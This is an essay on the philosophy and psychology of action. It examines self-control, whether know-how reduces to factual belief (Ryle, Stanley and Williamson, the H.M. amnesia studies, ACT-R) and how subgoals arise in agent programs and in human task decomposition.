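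The feeling of effort is usually unpleasant, and some theories explain this by its role in choosing what to do. On the opportunity-cost theory, an activity feels more effortful when the person could be doing something more valuable. Karl's practice paper should therefore feel harder during a match he wants to see than during a gardening programme. But to guide his choice, his brain would also have to estimate the cost of activities he hasn't started, and people feel effort only in what they are already doing. Another theory is that the feeling keeps people from becoming too absorbed in one task. Someone concentrating on a Sudoku, for example, may not notice a smell of gas.

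### Wanting to exercise control

A defender of the goal-belief account can accept that Ruth performs control actions and still explain them by her desire to pass and her belief that ignoring her phone will help. Altehenger points out that desires determine control actions even on the divided-mind account. The philosopher Jay Wallace thinks this would leave people as bystanders to their own actions, because they simply find themselves with the desires they have. He proposes a capacity for choice that desires don't constrain at all. Altehenger thinks a divided mind is enough, since people can use control actions to bring their behaviour into line with their judgement.

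Watzl goes further and argues that self-control requires neither a divided mind nor any special willpower. Christina has resolved to go for a run, but on her way home she stops outside a pastry shop and finds she would rather have a cookie. A preference leads to action partly by directing a person's attention, so she notices how delicious the cookies look. She can prefer the cookie and at the same time prefer not to dwell on it. If she acts on the second preference by turning her attention elsewhere, wanting the cookie no longer leads her to eat it. Often she will then come to prefer the run.

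There is some evidence that attention has this kind of influence. Watzl cites an experiment by Ian Krajbich and colleagues in which the time people spent looking at each of two images largely predicted which one they chose. Much of this effect remained after the experimenters allowed for how much people liked each image.

Mele's critics could raise the same doubt here as they did about Ian, since someone who most wants a cookie might be expected to want to keep thinking about it. Watzl answers that a preference draws attention to its object without making the person want to attend to it. This seems right, because many smokers who want a cigarette would be glad to stop thinking about cigarettes.

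Watzl intends this as a defence of the Humean view that people have only one kind of motivational system, but he also concludes that explaining action requires attention as well as beliefs and desires, because what a person wants and believes doesn't determine how their attention is distributed. Sripada's forklift suggests a similar limit. Wanting to exercise control can explain why Ruth turns back to her practice paper, but not how well she keeps her mind on it. Karl may want just as much to stop thinking about the match and still find himself listening for the score.

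## The view that skill and know-how cannot be reduced to beliefs

Ruth and Karl both reach a question about conditional probability ten minutes before the end of an exam. Both can recite the rule that the probability of A given B is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. Both want the marks and are concentrating as hard as they can. In the question, 20% of students skip lectures, and 12% of all students both skip lectures and fail. Ruth divides 0.12 by 0.2 and writes that a student who skips lectures has a 0.6 chance of failing. Karl multiplies the two numbers, sees that the answer is absurd, and runs out of time.

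Many philosophers would say that Karl knows the rule but doesn't know how to use it. If know-how is different in kind from knowledge of facts, no list of Karl's goals and beliefs will explain his answer. The same would be true of resisting temptation if Sripada is right that self-control is a skill. Intellectualists, however, think knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge, which would mean Karl is missing either a fact or some way of grasping it.

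### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked intellectualism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He observed that people can consider a proposition intelligently or stupidly, just as they can do anything else. If acting intelligently always meant considering a proposition first, and considering it intelligently, nobody could ever begin. Philosophers disagree about exactly how the argument goes. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

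- Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- To use their knowledge of a proposition, people have to contemplate it.

Suppose Ruth does the division, using her knowledge of how to find a conditional probability. Suppose also that this knowledge consists in knowing a proposition, and that she has to contemplate the proposition before she can use it. Contemplating is also something she does, so she has to know how to do it. That requires knowing and contemplating another proposition, and so on without end, so she would never write anything down. People do act, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the claim that know-how consists in knowing propositions.

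Intellectualists blame Ryle's regress on the other two assumptions. People seem to need know-how only for what they do intentionally. A clown who trips on purpose uses knowledge of how to trip, but a clumsy man who trips by accident doesn't. A driver who brakes because she knows the light is red may think about the light without intending to. If so, her thinking doesn't require know-how, and the regress stops after one step. In *Against intellectualism* (2005), Alva Noë doesn't defend Ryle's regress but suggests that a similar argument succeeds. He replies that such thinking might be intentional but unconscious, though it is hard to see why it always would be.

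The premise about contemplation is even easier to reject. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door, without putting it into words, even silently.

Ryle's followers can replace the contemplation requirement with a weaker claim, that using a piece of knowledge takes know-how. Stanley answers that if using factual knowledge takes further know-how, then using know-how should too, so Ryle's own view would face the same regress. The philosopher Brian Weatherson gives a version of the regress argument that is harder to answer. Remembering to check the blind spot while reversing is intelligent even if the driver didn't intend to remember. People can also be good or bad at applying what they know, since they can bring the right or wrong maxim to a situation. If applying knowledge well takes know-how, and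 know-how is more knowledge of the same sort, the regress returns.

Intellectualists can say that applying knowledge well is only evidence of know-how and need not be guided by it. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why the right formula occurs to Ruth and not to Karl, who knows the same formulas.

Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this too but still can't see it, and adding more statements of the same kind doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to carry out an operation. Stanley replies that a student who won't draw the conclusion doesn't really understand the word "if". This reply depends on a controversial theory of meaning, and it makes understanding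 depend partly on what the student is disposed to do.

Carroll's student has the same trouble as Smith's John, who never combined his wish to get muscly with his belief about exercise. Giving John the further belief that he ought to combine them would not help, because he would have to combine that belief with them too.

### Knowing that this is a way to do it

The most influential intellectualist theory comes from *Knowing How* (2001) by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, which starts from grammar. "Ruth knows where to find the library" is true if Ruth knows an answer to the question of where she could find it. By analogy, "Ruth knows how to make pasta" is true if she knows an answer to the question of how she could make it. One answer is enough, since a cook with a single recipe knows how to make pasta.

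*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* gives their analysis for a cyclist called Hannah. Slightly reworded, it says that Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some method, *w*, for which both of these are true:

- Hannah knows that she could ride a bicycle by *w*.
- She grasps this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

Other languages weaken the grammatical argument. French and Italian speakers can say that someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a verb for know-how that never takes a question or a that-clause. Stanley thinks the French and Italian sentences contain a hidden "how", but that doesn't explain the Russian verb. An intellectualist can still argue that if a sentence with the Russian verb means the same as an English one, both are true in the same circumstances. In any case, grammar is better evidence of how people describe Karl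 than of what went wrong in his head.

The analysis needs its second condition because of cases like this one. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner correctly believes this, but might still drown if someone threw them into the pool.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Stanley and Williamson compared the practical kind with thinking of oneself as "I". A man who sees someone with burning trousers in a mirror, but takes the mirror for a window, may feel only concern. When he realises that he is looking at himself, he thinks of the same man in a new way and starts beating out the flames. Similarly, the beginner and the swimmer could know the same fact about the same method of swimming, but only the swimmer thinks of that method in the way that leads to swimming. A contribution to Minds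 Online notes that critics have called this idea obscure, because it names the difference between the two people without explaining it.

Stanley later tried to do without the practical mode. He suggested that the beginner knows only how they could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how they could swim with their body as it is now. The philosopher Ephraim Glick answered with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown if she tried to swim.

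### Pavese's programs

Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations the system can already perform and combines them. On her view, people represent a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can execute.

Two pupils multiply 23 by 14. One works out 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 4 = 92, and adds them to get 322. The other works out 23 × 7 = 161 and doubles it to get 322. They have the same ability in the sense that they give the same answers, but they run different programs. A third pupil can recite the first method but can't multiply by a single digit, and so can't execute the instruction "multiply 23 by 4". This pupil knows the method without representing it practically.

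This is an improvement because it identifies what the beginner in the pool lacks. It also explains why know-how comes in degrees, since a learner can master a program part by part. Ryle thought factual knowledge could not come in degrees.

The philosopher John Koethe had already objected that practical modes of presentation presuppose the know-how they were meant to explain. Pavese's account avoids the simplest form of this objection, since it explains the ability to do the whole task by abilities to do its parts, and the smallest parts needn't involve any know-how. But the account still relies on abilities. The first and third pupils differ because one can multiply 23 by 4 and the other can't, and calling this a difference in how they represent a proposition doesn't make it a difference in what they take to be true. A theory in which having the right belief requires having the ability is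 therefore little help to someone who wants to explain action by goals and beliefs alone.

Know-how may require more than ability. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a woman smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates her tapping on the packet, which she does without noticing. She can annoy him whenever she tries, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about what works. Intellectualists take cases like this to show that doing something intentionally requires true beliefs, or even knowledge, about the means.

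McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, denies that every action depends on a belief about means. Someone who wants to flex a finger just flexes it, without believing that contracting certain muscles would be a good means. Even people who act on detailed beliefs about means therefore seem to reach a point where they simply do something. Pavese's programs also end in steps that a person simply carries out. Practice might then add to what people believe or to what they can do without further beliefs, and researchers have studied this question in people who practise a task and then forget having done so.

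### H.M. and the mirror

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes of a man known as H.M., to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of most new facts and events. Milner, Corkin and Teuber's *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (1968) reports that in 1962 he scored 118 on an intelligence test and 64 on a memory scale, where 100 is average on both. He later spent six months of weekdays mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames and could not describe the job.

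In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported a test in which H.M. traced a star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. Anyone who tries this moves the pencil the wrong way at first. According to Atlantic OER's *Introduction to Memory*, H.M. did 30 trials over three days. He improved a great deal, though each day he had no memory of having done the task before. In a 2013 summary for the American scientific society AAAS, Milner described his rate of learning as normal, but the original report gave no figures from healthy people for comparison.

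In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did and retained it as well over 24 hours, despite remembering little about the sessions. The patients could also transfer the skill to a new pattern, so they hadn't just memorised the movements for one shape. According to Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, H.M. did seven trials in each session, on three successive days and then after a week, 15 days and nearly a year, and still had the skill at the end.

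Tranel, Damasio and colleagues compared 28 people with amnesia and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, which involves keeping a stylus on a moving target. All 28 patients learned normally, so the result does not depend on one unusual patient.

For years researchers treated motor skills as an exception to the rule that amnesia affects all memory. Squire (2020) recalls that this changed when he and his graduate student Neal Cohen had patients read mirror-reversed words, a task that had little to do with movement. In their 1980 study, people with amnesia learned the skill as quickly as healthy people and kept it for at least three months, although they remembered the task and the words poorly. Cohen and Squire connected the finding with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. They took the terms "declarative" and "procedural" from artificial intelligence, where researchers had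 seen them as two useful ways to represent the same information, and proposed that the brain keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate.

Experiments on monkeys also gave some support for two separate systems. Monkeys with damage like H.M.'s could learn to tell difficult patterns apart, which took as many as 300 trials, but did badly with easy pairs of objects that healthy monkeys learned in about ten. Monkeys with damage to nearby white matter showed the reverse. Together these results appear to be a double dissociation, in which each kind of damage spares what the other impairs, and this is stronger evidence of two systems than either result alone. But Squire attributes the white-matter monkeys' failure to a problem with vision, not with learning skills.

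By 1988 Squire had replaced "procedural" with "nondeclarative", because amnesia also spared learning that was hard to call skill, such as classical conditioning. People with amnesia therefore keep a mixture of abilities that depend on different parts of the brain, and some of these abilities have little to do with know-how in Ryle's sense.

### What H.M. had to be told

Several philosophers have used these findings against intellectualism. They argue that if one system stores facts and another stores skills, know-how can't be knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reply that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the task, and that he used them while drawing even though he forgot them afterwards. They cite a study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave people with amnesia unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could work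 out by looking at them. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if someone explained the tools again each day.

Stanley and Krakauer conclude that H.M. didn't acquire a skill, just as a tennis player who needed someone to explain rackets and backhands before every match would not count as skilled. They argue that a skilled person knows what to do to start the activity, and that this is factual knowledge, such as an archer's knowledge that she can shoot by fitting an arrow to the bow. This knowledge also explains why experts can make mistakes on purpose, as Aristotle noted. H.M. improved in "motor acuity", meaning that his movements became smoother and varied less. They compare this to getting better at seeing the angle of a line, which people can do without learning any facts about lines.

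Stanley and Krakauer are right that H.M. needed instructions. But if he heard the same instructions on the first day and the third, they can't explain why he made fewer errors on the third. His goal hadn't changed either. Stanley and Krakauer accept this, since they hold that skill combines knowledge with acuity and that acuity may need no knowledge. So although they oppose Ryle's followers, they agree with them that something besides goals and beliefs makes practised people better. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to use the word "skill" for the whole combination or for the part that H.M. kept. *Knowledge and skill*, a commentary on their paper, finds an apparent contradiction here, because their argument that skill depends on knowledge starts by treating the two as separate kinds of thing.

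Their account fits sport well. High jumpers had to learn that they could go over the bar backwards before they could practise doing it. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, also connects factual knowledge with how top athletes keep improving.

L.S.J., a later patient with amnesia, had lost much of her general knowledge, including which artists had painted famous works. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, Emma Gregory and colleagues found that she still had factual knowledge connected with four of her old skills: art, music, flying and driving. They think this fits Stanley and Krakauer's view, since the facts survived along with the skills. The finding could also mean that the brain stores such facts differently from other facts. Calling them all "beliefs" would then hide a difference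 that matters for predicting what she can do.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Many experts can't say how they do what they do, so their know-how doesn't seem to be declarative. Stanley and Krakauer deny that this shows a lack of factual knowledge. A punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers can put up his fists and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." Either that counts as stating what he knows, or people have plenty of ordinary factual knowledge that they can't state.

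Ball players are a harder case, because they can be wrong about what they do. While a ball is in the air, their gaze jumps ahead of it at least once, but they believe they follow it the whole way. An intellectualist can say that they also have a correct belief about their method. On one common definition, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, so a player who regularly catches the ball by a certain method counts as believing that the method works.

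The problem with this reply is that if Ruth's right answers are enough to show that she has the practical belief, and Karl's wrong answers are enough to show that he lacks it, the belief can't explain why she answered correctly. Saying that she has the belief is then as empty as saying that Karl must have most wanted to watch football because he watched it.

### From an intention to a movement

Even someone with the right beliefs has to turn them into movements. Suppose Ruth intends to pick up her mug by the handle. She can state this intention and reason from it, for example to infer that she should put down her pen first. Her brain also has to represent how wide to open her hand and how far to turn her wrist, but she can't use these motor representations as premises in her reasoning. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia (2014) argued that intentions and motor representations both represent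 the outcome of the action. If the two were independent, Ruth could intend to grasp the handle while her hand went for the rim. The problem of explaining why they normally agree is known as the interface problem.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own answer is that an intention can get part of its content from a motor representation. People can think of a shade they have no name for as "that colour", and the sample in front of them determines which colour they mean. Similarly, a person can intend to do *that*, where a motor representation determines what "that" is. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie (2017) objected that this assumes what it should explain. Ruth's intention can point to the right motor representation only if that representation is already available, and the problem was to explain how her intention makes it available.

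They proposed that people have "executable" concepts of some actions. Each of these concepts is linked to a motor schema, a stored outline of a type of movement with some details left open. Ruth's intention to grasp the handle activates her schema for grasping, and what she sees fills in the distance and the width. A person who has only watched ballet may have a concept of a pirouette, but not an executable one. This account describes the order of events better, but the link between concept and schema presumably comes from practice, so anyone who uses executable concepts to explain skill still has to explain what practice does.

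In Ellen Fridland's 2020 account, a skill is a function from intentions to actions, which several control structures carry out, including attention and strategic control. Factual knowledge is also one of these structures, because strategic control needs it. A tennis player might use this knowledge in deciding to switch from a groundstroke to a drop shot, while motor control adjusts the swing. Fridland argues that factual knowledge can't account for all of this control. Intellectualists answer that nobody controls an action without knowing what they are doing, and Pavese has extended her own theory by counting motor representations as practical representations that don't involve concepts.

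An experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer, which Stanley and Krakauer cite, supports Fridland on this point. Participants moved a cursor towards a target, but the experimenters had rotated its path by 45 degrees. When the experimenters told them to cancel the rotation by aiming at a neighbouring target, they did so almost at once. But as they practised, their movements drifted and their errors grew, because their motor systems were also adapting to the rotation. This happened even though they had the right goal and a correct belief about how to achieve it.

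### How practice turns facts into rules

The psychologist John Anderson developed a detailed theory of how people get from knowing a fact to being able to use it. An early version appeared in *The Architecture of Cognition* (1983), and the current one, ACT-R, is a computer model of the mind. Its declarative memory stores facts, and its procedural memory stores rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The model repeatedly compares its rules with its current goal and the available information, and applies one that matches.

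When Ruth first learned about conditional probability, she had only the formula, as a fact, and some general rules for using formulas:

- IF the goal is to find a quantity, THEN try to recall a formula for it.
- IF the goal is to find a quantity and a formula for it has come to mind, THEN put the numbers into the formula.

When two rules fire in succession like this, ACT-R can merge them and build the recalled fact into the result:

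- IF the goal is to find the probability of A given B, and the probabilities of "A and B" and of B are available, THEN divide the probability of "A and B" by the probability of B.

The new rule no longer requires Ruth to recall the formula. In ACT-R, firing a rule typically takes 50 milliseconds. If recalling the formula takes 400 milliseconds, the old route takes 500 and the new one 50. With the new rule, she also can't fail by recalling the wrong formula under pressure.

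Learning a rule takes repetition. ACT-R gives each rule a number called its utility and usually fires the matching rule with the highest utility, with some random variation. A new rule can start at zero, and each time the model creates it again, its utility moves part of the way towards that of the rule it came from. If the old rule's utility is 10 and the gap closes by a fifth each time, the new rule reaches 2 after one repetition, 6.7 after five and 8.9 after ten. Once the new rule starts to fire, its utility can overtake the old rule's because it gets results sooner. On this theory, Karl, who stopped after a week, may have the same fact as Ruth but a rule too weak to be useful.

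Ruth's rule doesn't behave like a belief about how to find conditional probabilities, though someone could call it one. Suppose the next question gives the 0.6 and the 20% and asks what proportion of students both skip lectures and fail. Someone who believes the formula can rearrange it and multiply 0.6 by 0.2 to get 0.12. The rule for dividing is useless here because its conditions don't match. Unlike a belief, which can serve many goals, a rule like this serves only the kind it was built for. Researchers can use this difference to test which of the two a person is using, without first deciding what to call it.

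ACT-R can also explain why H.M. needed instructions: a rule can't fire until the goal and the relevant information are in place. But it fits Ruth's skill in statistics better than H.M.'s motor skill, because he never had a set of facts about muscle movements to turn into rules.

Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what role facts play once someone is an expert. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared rules to the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which riders have to remove to ride well. Choking under pressure seems to support his view, since anxiety may make people think about movements that would otherwise go smoothly. Barbara Montero has questioned this evidence and argues that experts can think about what they are doing without performing worse. Wayne Christensen and colleagues (2019) defend a "mesh" theory, which holds that skilled action combines automatic processes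 with deliberate control. This seems the most plausible view for activities in which conditions change. A pianist may not need to think about each finger, but still has to decide how to play a passage in an unfamiliar hall.

### What an attribution has to include

Suppose an observer wants to predict Ruth's and Karl's answers, and knows that both want to pass and both believe the formula. If Ryle was right, the observer also has to know what each of them can do, which is separate from their goals and beliefs. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the observer has to describe their beliefs more fully, by including whether each student grasps the formula in a practical way. If Stanley and Krakauer are right, the observer has to know both which facts guide each student's choice of method and how well practice has refined the student's execution of it.

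The difference between these matters little for prediction. Both students will recite the formula correctly if asked what they believe, so the observer has to give them problems to get the missing information. A language model may likewise state a method that it then fails to carry out. Stanley and Williamson themselves move closer to this view in a later paper, *Skill*, which treats skill as a disposition to gain knowledge in new situations. Two people who know the same things now can therefore differ in what they will know when they face a question.

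The defence that skill explains only whether people succeed, not what they try to do, works for H.M., who tried to trace the same star every time. It works less well for Ruth and Karl. When Ruth read the question, she recognised it as one about conditional probability and tried to divide. Karl believed the same formula but didn't recognise that it applied, so he never tried to divide.

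## Whether subgoals follow from goals and beliefs

Ruth divides 0.12 by 0.2 to answer the question, and she wants to answer the question because she wants to pass. Most of her three months of revision has the same structure. A defender of the goal-belief account can explain this by saying that someone who wants an end and believes that something leads to it already wants that thing. If so, explaining Ruth's goals and beliefs also explains her subgoals.

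### Wanting the means

Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, examines constitutivism about instrumental desire, whose best-known defender is Smith. Cox calls a desire instrumental if the person's other desires, together with beliefs about means, rationally explain it. In an example of Hume's, a man exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Smith held that such a man's desire to exercise is "nothing over and above" his desire for health and his belief that exercise preserves it, provided the two are suitably related. On the rival causal view, the desire for health and the belief cause the desire to exercise, which is a separate state of mind.

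One argument for Smith's thesis is that if Jane wants to stay healthy, believes that exercise will keep her healthy and is fully rational, she must want to exercise. According to the argument, the best explanation of this "must" is that her wanting to exercise consists in that desire, that belief and her rationality. Cox replies that "fully rational" is ambiguous. If it means that Jane meets every requirement of rationality, then wanting to exercise is part of what makes her rational, just as paying tax is part of obeying the law, so her rationality can't be part of what the wanting consists in. If it means that she is disposed to meet the requirements, she could have that disposition and still not want to exercise, so it's no longer true that she must want to.

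Cox accepts a different argument, based on how instrumental desires come and go. They usually vanish as soon as the person loses the end or the belief about the means. Smith's thesis explains this without further assumptions, whereas the causal view has to assume that the desire stays dependent on its causes, as a lamp stays lit only while the switch is on. Cox would expect such a dependence to fail occasionally, leaving "stray" desires for means to ends the person no longer has, and holds that nobody has observed any. The extra desire that the causal view posits is also not needed to explain action, because wanting health and believing in exercise are already enough to get a rational person exercising. Cox regards the question as empirical and thinks a more advanced cognitive science could settle it either way.

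The claim about stray desires seems hasty, because an overfed animal may go on pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Cox could answer that this is habit, and that the animal has no desire to press the lever. That would save the thesis about desire, but Cox would have to concede that an agent can keep pursuing a step after the reason for it has gone. Smith's phrase "a suitable relation" also has to cover more than having the desire and the belief, since John, in Smith's example, had both but hadn't put them together.

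### Many ways to divide an end

Even a perfectly rational Ruth can divide her work in many ways. Suppose she studies her twelve topics in syllabus order and only has to decide where to pause for a practice paper. There are eleven gaps between topics, and she can pause or not at each, which gives 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 plans. If she believed that every plan would get her through the exam, the simple answer would imply that she wants all 2,048, but she can follow only one. She has probably never thought of most of these plans, and so has no beliefs about them.

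An agent can also keep pursuing a subgoal after it stops serving the original goal. Ruth might be making flashcards to memorise formulas for an exam when the university announces that students may bring a formula sheet. If wanting the flashcards consisted only of wanting to pass and believing that they help, she would stop at once, but many people in her position would finish the set.

Programmers of artificial agents have had to give their programs a way to produce subgoals and rules for removing them, because a program does neither by default.

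### Stored methods and options

A common solution is to store methods for breaking tasks down. In the agent languages that Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, set out to improve, a programmer writes rules with three parts: a task, a condition that the agent has to believe before using the rule, and a series of steps. Two rules for a student might be:

- To revise for an exam, if old papers are available: do a paper, mark it, and study the weakest topic.
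- To revise for an exam, if there are no old papers: read the notes, write some questions, and answer them.

Some of these steps, such as studying the weakest topic, are tasks with rules of their own. The agent keeps replacing tasks with steps until it reaches actions it can perform directly. The result is a task hierarchy. Usually the agent chooses a rule for a task only when it reaches that task, and tries another if the first one fails. Sardina and Padgham's language also lets the agent work through the hierarchy before acting, to make sure that some series of choices succeeds.

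Two agents with the same goal and the same beliefs about the exam will therefore pursue different subgoals if they have different rules. A defender of the goal-belief account could count each rule as a belief about how to revise, but the rule, like Ruth's rule for dividing probabilities, works only for its own task and may contain no information about the purpose of the revision.

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed another approach for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards what to do in each situation. They called its building blocks options. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) describes the three parts of an option: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy that selects an action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for walking to the library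 might start anywhere on campus, pick a turning at every corner, and stop at the library door. An option controls what the agent does until it stops, so an agent that learns halfway that the library is closed will still walk to the door unless the stopping rule covers that case.

Solway and colleagues simulated agents that had to find the shortest way through a set of connected rooms. An agent with options for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one with no options, but an agent with options for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either. So an agent with bad subgoals can learn more slowly than one with none.

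### A goal with plans and a condition for giving up

Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), tried to combine the stored methods of practical systems with an explicit description of what the agent is trying to achieve. They write a goal as

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

where *s* is the state the agent seeks, *P* is a set of plans for reaching it, and *f* is a condition for giving up. Both *s* and *f* are conditions on what the agent believes, and they can't both be true at once. Each plan in *P* comes with a condition for using it, and if several plans qualify, the agent may take any of them. It then pursues the goal as follows:

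- If *s* or *f* is already true, it does nothing.
- Otherwise it starts a plan that qualifies.
- If *s* becomes true while it is carrying out the plan, it abandons the rest of the plan and the goal has succeeded. If *f* becomes true, it abandons the plan and the goal has failed.
- If the plan ends with neither true, it tries again from wherever it now is.

The agent therefore stops when *s* or *f* becomes true and at no other time. If neither ever does, it carries on forever.

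Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. Here *s* is that the cat is where there is food, *f* is that there is no food anywhere, and *P* contains methods for surveying the room, planning a path and following it. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once it is on the chair, someone moves the chair out of reach of the table, so the cat plans a new route by way of a shelf. When it lands on the shelf, it finds food there, eats it, and forgets about the table. In another version, the person moves the food instead of the chair, and the cat reaches the table as planned but finds nothing to eat.

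The declarative part of the goal consists of *s* and *f*. Without it, the cat would have only a procedure to carry out:

| What happens | Cat with *s*, *P* and *f* | Cat with only *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the chair | Finds another route | Gives up once its stored plans run out |
| There is food on the shelf | Stops and eats | Carries on to the table |
| Someone takes the food off the table | Starts looking again | Reaches the table and counts this as success |
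| All the food has gone | Gives up | Cannot tell that trying again is pointless |

All four mistakes come from confusing whether a plan succeeds with whether the goal is achieved. A cat with *s* and *f* but no *P* would have the opposite problem. It could recognise food when it got there, but it would have to work out every route from scratch, in a house where the furniture often moves. It could also adopt goals it had no way to achieve, such as stopping the rain.

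Winikoff and colleagues wanted goals to persist until the agent achieves them or they become impossible, and the procedure above guarantees this. A programmer can give the agent a different commitment strategy, such as Rao and Georgeff's, by choosing a different *f*. Winikoff and colleagues also wanted the agent to know which goals it has and to avoid pursuing goals that conflict. A cat that wants both to eat and to scratch the table can do both if it eats on the table, but not if it plans to eat on the shelf.

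To find such conflicts, Winikoff and colleagues distinguish the subgoals that appear in every plan for a goal from those that appear in only some. This distinction partly explains how a goal determines its subgoals. If every method Ruth knows for passing includes learning the formula for conditional probability, an observer who knows her goal and her methods can predict from these that she will try to learn it, but not whether she will finish probability before regression.

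Some goals are already about actions. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, distinguish goals-to-be, such as being fit, from goals-to-do, such as going for a run. They point out that a goal-to-do needn't be a complete plan, because someone can have the goal of either running or swimming without having decided which. They define any goal as a preferred course of events that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about". This definition suits designers, who have little use for a goal that a program does nothing about. Applied to people, it would mean that Janet, who craves a mango but won't go shopping, has no goal of getting one, and that Karl lost the goal of passing when he stopped work. It would also make effort part of having a goal, when effort is one of the things that goals are supposed to explain. Even for programs, van Riemsdijk and colleagues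 have to allow for suspended goals, on which the agent is spending no effort.

### Dropping a subgoal in time

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) works well for the cat's main goal but can make an agent persist too long with a subgoal. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds it sold out, though the shop has bottled water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a well-known agent language, might give up on quenching its thirst. An agent written in a language that uses the original version of Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) might wait indefinitely for a delivery, because it has no soda yet and getting some is still possible.

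Sardina and Padgham changed the rules so that the agent drops the soda and buys water. Their agent gives up a subgoal when it achieves or abandons the higher goal that the subgoal serves. It also gives up a subgoal if it is stuck and has another way to reach a higher goal. Before changing its approach to the higher goal, it tries any alternatives at lower levels, so that it keeps as much as possible of what it has already done. But they acknowledge that an agent may still never count as stuck if it always has something left to try, even if nothing it tries ever works.

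In these programs, subgoals are separate states with their own success conditions, as the causal view holds, and programmers had to add rules to keep them in line with the goals they serve. The earlier versions could leave an agent waiting for soda it didn't need, much as an agent in a maze might collect a key that opens nothing. This supports Cox's point that the causal view requires an extra mechanism, but it also shows that such a mechanism is possible. People who finish their flashcards may have one that works imperfectly.

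### How people divide a task

A programmer gives the programs their subgoals, whereas people find their own. Solway and colleagues proposed that the best way to divide a set of tasks is the one that lets an agent discover the solutions by trial and error in the fewest attempts, on average. In many environments, this favours subgoals at bottlenecks, such as doorways, that connect regions with few other links between them.

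In the first experiment, forty people learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map. They learned only which three locations were next to each one. Before making deliveries between random locations, they chose where to put a bus stop they could reach from anywhere. Two locations formed a bottleneck between the halves of the town. After an adjustment for chance, people picked these first 4.4 times as often as the others, although every location had the same number of neighbours.

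Asking for a bus stop might have made people think about bottlenecks. In a second experiment, ten people instead named locations on the shortest route between two places, in any order, and tended to name the bottleneck first. In a third, 21 people judged whether a location was on the shortest route, and they gave correct answers faster when it was at the bottleneck.

The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The optimal division has three regions, one for each position of the largest disc. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one that crossed between regions once and one that crossed twice. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose the solution with one crossing and seven mostly chose the other. A preference for shorter solutions can't explain this difference.

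Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put the cost of planning directly into their theory. They give the example of someone who has to get from work to the post office and finds it easier to plan a route through a familiar café. In the theory, each leg of a journey has the value

−(steps taken) − (time spent searching for the route)

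and the best subgoals are those that give the highest average total over all the journeys a person may have to make. Suppose every junction offers three ways on and the post office is six steps away. Someone who checked every route of up to six steps would examine 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 of them. If the café is four steps from each end, planning the two legs separately means examining only 2 × (3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 240. Going through the café adds two steps to the walk but saves 852 units of search. If one step costs as much as checking one route, the journey is worth −248 with the café and −1,098 without it.

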